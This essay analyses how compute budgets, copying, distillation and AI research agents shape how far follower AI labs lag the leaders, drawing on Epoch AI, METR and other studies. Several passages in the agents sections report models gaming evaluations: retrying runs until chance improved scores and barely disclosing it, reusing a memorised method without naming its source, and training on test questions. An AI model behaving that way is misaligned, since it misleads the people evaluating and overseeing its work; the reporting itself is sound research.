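Leading companies raise their budgets over time. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the large company in the example tripled its spending every year, it would score 74 in year 3 and lead the smaller company by 24 points instead of 10. The smaller company would still get the capability in year 2, so a rising budget at the top widens the gap without delaying the spread of capabilities the leader already has.

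Developers also do not all get the same improvements. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but published almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Some large companies also design their own chips, which they can probably use more cheaply than outsiders can.

Proprietary methods seem to matter most below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separated the effects of scale, shared methods and proprietary methods on model performance. It found that shared and proprietary methods contributed equally to making smaller, cheaper models perform like older, larger ones. A follower that has only shared methods therefore gets only part of the access effect.

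Even a published method may help a large developer more than a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. The study attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

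These experiments were tiny, and real frontier models are about 100,000 times larger. But if the pattern holds at that size, the smaller company in the example would gain less than tenfold a year from the same published advances, and its lag would grow even if nobody kept secrets.

### GPT-3 and its first replica

Cottier's estimates for Rethink Priorities compare GPT-3 with OPT-175B, Meta's reproduction of it two years later. Ranges in parentheses are 90% confidence intervals.

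| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper, mostly because of newer chips. Meta used Nvidia chips that can be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. If Meta got the full benefit, everything else made the run only about 1.2 times cheaper.

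Matching a model's performance can take less compute than copying the model itself. Meta could save little compute because it was copying GPT-3's design and size. By the spring of 2022, DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that correcting this would have cut the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent by about a factor of three. According to Pilz and colleagues, the company Mosaic, which was free to use newer methods, claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price.

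The cost of a whole project includes the experiments that a follower hopes to skip, but we can't tell from Cottier's estimates whether Meta needed fewer experiments than OpenAI. Cottier estimated both totals by multiplying the cost of the final run by the same rough factor, between two and five, to allow for preliminary work. The eightfold fall in total cost therefore mostly reflects the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run.

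The smaller team is a more plausible sign that reproducing a model is easier, since Meta's engineers could work from OpenAI's published design and settings. But they also had open-source software for large training runs that had improved in the meantime. The smaller team did not save much money, because compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project of this kind, by Cottier's estimate.

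Experience matters more through its effect on the compute bill. Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, but that four people with a combined two years of experience in training fairly large language models could have done it with about $10 million. The larger budget would have paid for more failed runs and less efficient ones. Both kinds of team had access to OpenAI's paper, but the less experienced team lacked tacit knowledge and would have had to make up for it by buying more compute.

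Meta was also slow. It finished training its replica about 19 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and took about four more months to publish it. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, only seven months after GPT-3 was published. This suggests a trade-off between speed and cost, since DeepMind moved too soon to gain much from cheaper chips and probably paid close to what OpenAI did.

Coming second gave DeepMind a reason to spend the money. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. A company that would otherwise have hesitated for a year starts a year sooner, but this gain does not show up in cost comparisons because its model may be just as expensive.

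### How much coming second saves

The amount leaders spend on exploration is a rough upper limit on what a follower can save. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, producing training data, and unreleased models. A follower that knew exactly what to do could in principle skip all of this and pay about a tenth as much.

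In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for such a saving in the compute spending of two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed it before going public in January 2026. If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. The last column of the table is calculated from that share.

| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Total spent per dollar of final run |
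|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

At face value, coming second saved Z.ai a factor of 1.3 and MiniMax a factor of 2.4, both far less than a factor of ten. MiniMax also had unusual help if, as Anthropic alleged, it collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use as training material.

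Even these modest savings are uncertain, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to a single video model, which they can only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers final runs' share of total spending to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

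The ratios may also understate what followers save. In dollars, MiniMax spent about $110 million outside its final runs, while OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion. Not all of the difference is a saving, because some of OpenAI's money went into research for later models, and MiniMax did not match OpenAI's best work. A proper test would compare everything two companies spent to reach the same level of capability, but nobody has published those figures.

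Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from the same spending data that followers still have to pay for experiments, even when they copy. One likely reason is that they rarely learn the full method. They know that something worked, and perhaps roughly how, but they still have to find a version that works with their own data and chips. Even a follower with full instructions on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for the training run.

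Knowing that a capability is possible can still help others a great deal in reproducing it. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, reasoning that other runners try harder once somebody has done it.

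The largest saving available only to followers may come from using the leader's finished model to produce training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a Google language model, with 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, which is appropriate when measuring only what the follower uses. DistilBERT is probably a favorable case, though. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold for a broad range of skills, and doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than the one it learned from could keep them all.

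All this makes a known level of capability cheaper to reach, but it narrows the gap between leaders and followers less than one might expect, because leaders also learn from followers. Leaders read the same papers, study open-weight models and hire researchers from poorer laboratories.

### How fast catching up gets cheaper

Other researchers have measured the rate of decline in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Their figures exclude the effect of cheaper chips but combine all other causes: better methods, better data and whatever followers learn from leaders.

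Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a widely discussed estimate of how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that had reached it, kept those that had used less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to measure the rate of decline.

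A weighted average of these lines gave a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, but the median line gave 16-fold. The average is higher because a few lines are extremely steep, including one that implies a fall of 30,000-fold a year. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the estimate mixed efficient leaders with inefficient ones. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 were widely believed to have made up for weaker methods with enormous amounts of compute. When a model like that is the first to reach some score, the next ordinary model seems to show spectacular progress. Shah suggested giving separate figures for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

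*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case of the problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. But OpenAI already had better methods when Grok 4 appeared, so the fivefold improvement was not the result of one month's work.

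Scher reran the analysis without the two models Shah had named. The average fell from nearly 60 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the high result, but still thought it too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks. A subtler objection remains, which is that several efficient leading models are missing from the data because their developers keep the training compute secret. Scher conceded that OpenAI's first reasoning model, for instance, might have reached Grok 3's score earlier and with less compute, which would make that line less steep. But Shah expected such omissions to bias the estimate downward overall.

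Scher and Shah disagreed less than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that an older estimate, in which the compute required falls threefold a year, was too low for catching up. When they were asked to forecast how much less compute a particular score would require a year later, Scher's central estimate was 20 times less and Shah's was about 13 times less.

Most other estimates are lower than 60-fold a year. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold, and a direct method much like Scher's gives about tenfold, with individual results from 2 to 400. Epoch AI's literature review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Epoch also acknowledged a serious weakness in some of its earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Shah's complaint is similar,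 and correcting for this weakness could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

The highest estimate of the annual efficiency gain is twenty times the lowest, but the lags they imply differ by less than fourfold. By the formula above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, 10 months at 16-fold and just under 7 months at 60-fold. Cheaper chips would shorten all three lags, and growth in the leader's budget could lengthen them.

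Some of the difference between the threefold rate and the faster ones reflects faster progress rather than the gain from coming second, and nobody has yet separated the two. The rates also aren't directly comparable, because the threefold figure comes from models built between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the training of base models, whereas the newer figures include some of the gains from later stages of training.

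### The cost of running a model

Newer models also reach high scores partly by using more computation on each question, which moves some of the cost from training to use. A follower could train such a model cheaply and still find it expensive to run.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured this running cost from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote during a benchmark by the lowest market price, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. The cost fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and about twelvefold on competition mathematics. The estimated fall on a software benchmark was similar, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

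Technical progress explains only part of this fall in price. Sellers of proprietary models may have cut their profit margins, so the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can offer and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed a roughly threefold fall in price each year to better methods.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can happen at once. If the price of a given amount of work falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much work, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The rise is less certain than the fall, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

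The large company in the hypothetical example spent the same amount each year to get higher scores. The real leaders have been paying more to train and run the models that set each new record, while the cost of matching an old record has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress on the science questions with higher running costs. A leader that sets a record this way owes part of it to higher spending, and a follower that waits for prices to fall can match it without learning much about how the leader did it.

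## What it takes to pass the leader

A follower can't overtake the leader by waiting for prices to fall, because the leader benefits from lower prices too. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked what else a developer with only a tenth of the leader's compute could do. Several companies are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

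Ho considers three routes. The follower can invent better methods faster than the leader does, copy the leader's methods, or train its own model on the output of the leader's model.

### Why copying is not enough

Ho thinks that only invention can take a follower past the frontier. To see why, suppose that a model's performance depends on its training compute, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of its developer's methods, $E$. The follower (F) then passes the leader (L) only if

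$$E_F\,C_F > E_L\,C_L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{E_F}{E_L} > \frac{C_L}{C_F}$$

To pass the leader with a tenth of its compute, the follower needs methods more than ten times as efficient as the leader's. Copying the leader's methods perfectly only makes $E_F$ equal to $E_L$, which gives the follower the model the leader could have built with a tenth of its compute.

A tenfold advantage is hard to achieve. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. At that rate, the follower would need methods a year ahead of the leader's just to match the leader's capabilities.

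Copying can still be a sensible first step. If the follower's methods start out a quarter as efficient as the leader's, it would need a 40-fold improvement to pass the leader, but only a tenfold one after copying what the leader knows. Ho adds that copying saves research money, which the follower can spend on its own inventions or on more compute.

The more compute a developer has, the less it needs to improve on the leader's methods to pass the leader. A developer with half the leader's compute needs methods twice as good, while one with equal compute needs only a small improvement. DeepMind had close to equal compute in 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and it soon built a better model.

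### Inventing with less compute

A shortage of compute gives researchers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. Ho mentions two that DeepSeek invented. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about the text it has read, so the model needs less memory to run. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model by having it answer the same question several times and rewarding each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be.

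Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes the industry analyst Brendan Burke, who says Chinese laboratories cut the computation required for attention by about a factor of ten. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Burke thinks American restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese laboratories to make this change, while American companies had enough compute to use a less efficient technique. Attention is only part of a model's computation, so the overall saving is less than tenfold.

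Leaders also have a reason to be cautious. If a risky new design fails in a training run ten times as large, it wastes ten times as much money.

Ho nevertheless expects leaders to invent faster. Testing an idea takes compute, especially to check whether something that works in a small model still works in a large one. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed the inventions that mattered most: modern transformer language models, the laws that predict how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models.

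That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an invention made at a rich company may not have needed the company's wealth. Google's researchers trained the largest model in their 2017 transformer paper on eight chips in three and a half days. Ho concedes that some of these discoveries may not have required much compute, but thinks it is significant that they happened at rich companies. They may have happened there mainly because the best researchers worked there. If so, a follower could hope to overcome its disadvantage by hiring well.

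A follower that invents a better method also has to keep the advantage long enough to use it. DeepSeek published both of its methods, so any leader could adopt them, and once a leader does, the follower's $E_F/E_L$ falls back toward one. Publishing brings prestige and helps with recruitment, but it's an odd policy for a company that can pass the leader only by having better methods.

### Copying a reasoning model

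In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, a language model trained by reward to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI described the general idea but not the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks, and published both the parameters and the method. DeepSeek had used GRPO to train a base model on problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding it for correct answers.

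Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and o1 about $4 \times 10^{25}$. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little to the total.

Most of the compute in both totals went into the base models. Even if both estimates are right, the tenfold difference mainly reflects how little compute DeepSeek needed to build a good general model by the end of 2024, several months after GPT-4o came out. It is a poor guide to how much less compute DeepSeek needed to copy o1's reasoning.

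With R1, DeepSeek combined two of Ho's routes. The goal and the general idea came from OpenAI, but DeepSeek had developed GRPO itself and published it for a different purpose months before o1 appeared. R1 still did not pass the leader. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.

Ho has also heard that Anthropic had a working version of a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. This is hearsay, but if it's true, Anthropic was probably already working on something similar. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so measuring from public dates understates the true lags.

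### Copying AlphaFold 2

Ho's other case is from biology, and it is clearer because we know more about what the followers knew. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals in CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics then tried to match it. They knew in outline that the system compared a protein with its relatives, used attention to find patterns in them, and went from there to the finished shape in one network. They did not know the exact design, what DeepMind had trained the network to optimize, or the techniques that had made the training work.

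The team published its program, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published the missing details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which Ho calculates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute.

With a rough outline, a small team got most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven months. It is less clear why they fell short. More compute might have closed some of the gap, but Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was also more efficient, which would mean the details DeepMind withheld mattered. Either way, the academics were on course to match AlphaFold 2 at best, and nothing they had learned about it could have helped them surpass it.

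### The four-minute mile

In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. Five more runners did it in the next two years, according to the technology blogger sriramk, who compares this to how AI companies followed OpenAI's o1. In the popular version of the story, runners believed no one could run that fast until Bannister did. AI researchers may need less persuading than those runners that a goal is achievable, but the people who approve their budgets are often harder to convince.

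The comparison leaves open how much the demonstration contributed. John Landy of Australia, the second man to run a mile in under four minutes, had already come within about two seconds of that time before Bannister's race and would probably have succeeded soon anyway.

sriramk offers three reasons why frontier models are so close to one another in ability: intense competition, a shared pool of ideas, and similar access to money and compute. None of the three requires anyone to learn from a rival's success. They would bring several companies to the same capability at about the same time even if each worked in complete secrecy, which is roughly what happened with the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025.

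To separate the effect of the demonstration from the effect of shared circumstances, we would need to know how long the followers would have taken without the demonstration. The only estimate in the cases so far is Cottier's guess that someone else would have taken six to 18 months to discover what GPT-3 revealed, and nobody has an estimate for reasoning models.

We also can't learn much from the four-minute mile about who can beat the first runner's time. Landy beat Bannister's time by more than a second 46 days later, but he was already one of the best milers in the world. Knowing that a mile could be run in under four minutes did not enable people with a tenth of Bannister's ability to do it.

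### What a copier still has to find out

MiniMax and Z.ai spend more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, partly to rediscover what the leaders keep secret. They also run experiments to invent new things. The spending figures don't separate the two purposes, so some of what looks like the cost of copying the leaders comes from trying to pass them. A company content to stay behind could probably spend less.

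In one study of companies in other industries that Ho cites, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for the efficiency of training methods, but the result weakly suggests that knowledge gained from other firms' research is valuable, though far from enough to replace ten times the compute.

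A follower that plans to overtake the leader later gets lasting benefits from the money it spends catching up. By the time it has reproduced a reasoning model, it has engineers who have seen such training go wrong, a stock of problems with checkable answers, and software for running the training at scale. It would need all of these to test an idea of its own.

### Training on the leader's output

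Training on the leader's output probably narrows the gap more than copying its methods does, but it generally doesn't take a developer past the leader. Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk to train on their output. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. In DeepSeek's own experiments, R1 scored 79.8% on a set of problems from a mathematics contest, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. None of the smaller models beat R1 on any of the three benchmarks that Epoch AI lists. To pass the model it learned from, a new model generally has to learn from its own trial and error, which requires large-scale training by reward and original work from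 its developer. The leader can also limit how much others learn from its output by not releasing its best model.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model that seemed to contradict all this. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It is built on two designs that Moonshot developed itself, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, so the company had clearly tried to invent as well as copy.

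Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a leaderboard where people compare web pages built by models. *Kimi K3实测*, from the Chinese technology blog 老编聊科技 (2026), gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 also beat Fable 5 on a test of long programming projects, 42 points to 35.

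*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a 2026 blog post by scaling01, looked at a wider range of results. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, two-thirds of which tested vision or work as an agent, and none seriously tested mathematics. When Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. By scaling01's estimate, K3 was about five months behind the American frontier. Moonshot itself said only that K3's performance approached Fable's, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

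K3 therefore advanced the frontier in web design, if people's preferences are a good measure of that, but was still catching up in mathematics and overall. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had passed Fable 5 on a different web-design leaderboard three weeks earlier. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes this to the model's use of templates and dependable layouts. If so, a model can win this sort of comparison by being consistent at one thing.

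Ho's argument allows for such cases. The tenfold gap is between total compute budgets, and a leader spreads its budget over many skills. A follower that concentrates on one skill may use nearly as much compute on it as the leader does, and would then need only slightly better methods to pass the leader. Ho also expects training on a leader's output to save much more compute when the follower wants only a narrow skill.

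It is harder to say whether K3 succeeded in web design through better methods. scaling01 argues that K3 may be nearly twice the size of Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models it beat, which would make those wins weaker evidence of efficiency. The estimate of Opus's size depends on a remark by the head of another company. Moonshot may also have trained K3 on American models' output, as the agencies allege. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much its methods, K3's size and any such training each contributed.

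scaling01 also thought that K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was because American companies were holding back stronger models. That guess has held up. OpenAI and Anthropic both had newer models out by early October. In November Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a widely used index. No developer with far less compute than the leaders has yet taken the overall lead.

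### Can AI agents invent, or only reproduce?

All these comparisons treat research as something people do, which is becoming less true. AI companies now give much of it to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. If agents are better at reproducing known results than at finding new ones, they might help followers more than leaders.

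Epoch AI directly tested whether AI agents can invent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to come up with a training method as good as a recently published one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper describing that method. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

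On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from Sol's knowledge of older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all.

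Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had evidently memorized details of the paper during training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

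Knowing the answer helped but did not make the task easy, just as OpenAI's paper did not make GPT-3 easy to copy. The newer models are more capable in general as well as better informed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowing the answer. The test was also hard, because Owen and Bye chose a successful human method from a literature full of less successful ideas. Most human researchers given the same task and the same 3,000 hours would presumably fail too.

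In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a vaguer task. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional chip time, and they did all the engineering without help. But the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

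The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. They proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never seriously changed course again. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, but dozens of rounds of automated review had also produced no acceptances.

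### Benchmarks for reproducing research

Agents do better when someone has already shown what a good result looks like. Kirgis and colleagues list several benchmarks where this has been done, including CORE-Bench, in which agents must reproduce published studies from the original code and data, and PostTrainBench, in which they must turn small base models into useful ones.

The task in PostTrainBench, where AI agents train base models, is close to what a follower does, because the companies that made the models have already trained them. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best agent in early 2026 scored 23.2%, less than half the 51.1% scored by the versions that the companies' own staff had trained. The base models averaged 7.5% without this training. Agents were improving quickly, as a model from September 2025 had scored 9.9%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test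 questions.

By November the best agents had nearly reproduced at least one published result. In one test in Vals AI's *RSI Index*, an agent has 24 hours to write a program that compresses a body of text, and is scored on how close it comes to a leading published compressor. Claude Fable 5.2 produced a file 0.6% larger than the published program's, at a cost of $443.

Agents can also beat a human record if the record is a single number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable set a new record for training a small image classifier quickly, using ideas that were new to that contest. Older models had mostly shortened the training schedule. But when the company Prime Intellect gave Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol a research task with quick feedback, none produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something already in the literature.

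Agents can both reproduce known results and improve on them when a computer can score each attempt, but they struggle when someone must first decide what is worth trying. Followers are in the first situation more often, because the leader's published results give them a target and they can measure their distance from it every day.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Leaders were the first to use these agents on a large scale, and one of them, Anthropic, let outsiders examine the results. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

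Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9-fold, though anything from 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold falls within the 95% confidence interval. METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of model ability. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

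This can be reconciled with the failed research papers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions and leave the engineering to agents, so the agents' poor judgment matters less than when they work alone.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the finding differently, as a case of catching up. nostalgebraist points out that progress at the frontier had already doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

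If that is right, Anthropic may have copied o1 in two weeks, as the story goes, but it would have taken a year to get the method's full benefit. That's quite possible, because large-scale reinforcement learning takes compute, problems to train on, and practice. But it would mean that how quickly a lab can copy an idea is of very little use in estimating how long it will take to catch up.

The two accounts disagree more about 2026 than about 2025. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the speed-up as of this autumn. Most of the evidence that could settle this is secret. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The company evidently believes that rivals could learn something useful even from measurements of its progress and descriptions of what was slowing it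 down.

On either account, Anthropic overtook OpenAI, and nostalgebraist notes that it now sets the frontier, as OpenAI did before. Like DeepMind in 2020, Anthropic was a follower with a very large supply of compute.

### Whom the agents help

Agents need compute to run, and this may matter more for the race than whether they are better at copying or inventing. Suppose that a company's research output depends on its research labor, $L$, and its compute for experiments, $K$:

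$$R = L^{a} K^{1-a}$$

The number $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how much labor counts compared with experiments. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute but only twice as many researchers. If labor and experiments count equally, so that $a = 0.5$, the leader produces $\sqrt{2 \times 10}$, or about 4.5, times as much research. If agents do the labor at both companies instead, in numbers proportional to each company's compute, the leader's compute advantage also gives it ten times the labor. It then produces ten times as much research, whatever the value of $a$.

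The size of this change depends on how much labor mattered to begin with. If $a$ is 0.9, the leader's advantage grows from 2.3-fold to tenfold, but if $a$ is 0.1, it was already 8.5-fold and changes little. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra labor from AI has already doubled the speed of AI progress as a whole, a shortage of compute for experiments cannot be as severe a limit as some economists believed, although it may become a severe limit later. That is evidence that $a$ is higher, and so that agents widen the gap.

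The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good agents, which overstates the follower's position. Leaders use their best models internally before anyone else can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the compute the public uses. The figure is loose, and most followers are much better off than the public, but leaders surely do have an advantage.

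Followers have some advantages. They can rent the leaders' released models, and their own models are not far behind in some of the skills that research needs. For example, scaling01 found Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI calculations run fast on a chip. Agents that can reproduce a published result overnight also help leaders' discoveries spread faster, at least when leaders publish them.

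In April 2026, Ho judged that leaders were getting perhaps noticeable but not decisive help from their own models. Ho expected this help to become much more important within a few years, enough to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. If METR's central estimate is right, that was happening at Anthropic by October.

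## How far behind followers are

A leader that speeds up its research with its own models widens the capability gap, but the lag may stay the same. How the two relate depends on how fast the frontier moves. If the frontier rises $v$ points a year and a follower is $m$ months behind it, the capability gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{m}{12}\,v$$

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its speed. If the whole frontier did the same, it would rise 28 points a year.

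| Frontier's rise per year | Capability gap for a four-month lag | Lag for an 8-point capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2.0 points | 16 months |
| 14 points | 4.7 points | 6.9 months |
| 28 points | 9.3 points | 3.4 months |

If a follower reached every level exactly four months after the leader through both speed-ups, the gap in their scores would grow from 2 points to 9.3. Judged by scores alone, the follower would seem to be falling badly behind, though its delay would not have changed.

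### How the index works

The index uses a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, as scaling01 explains. For a model with capability $C$, the predicted score on a benchmark is essentially

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

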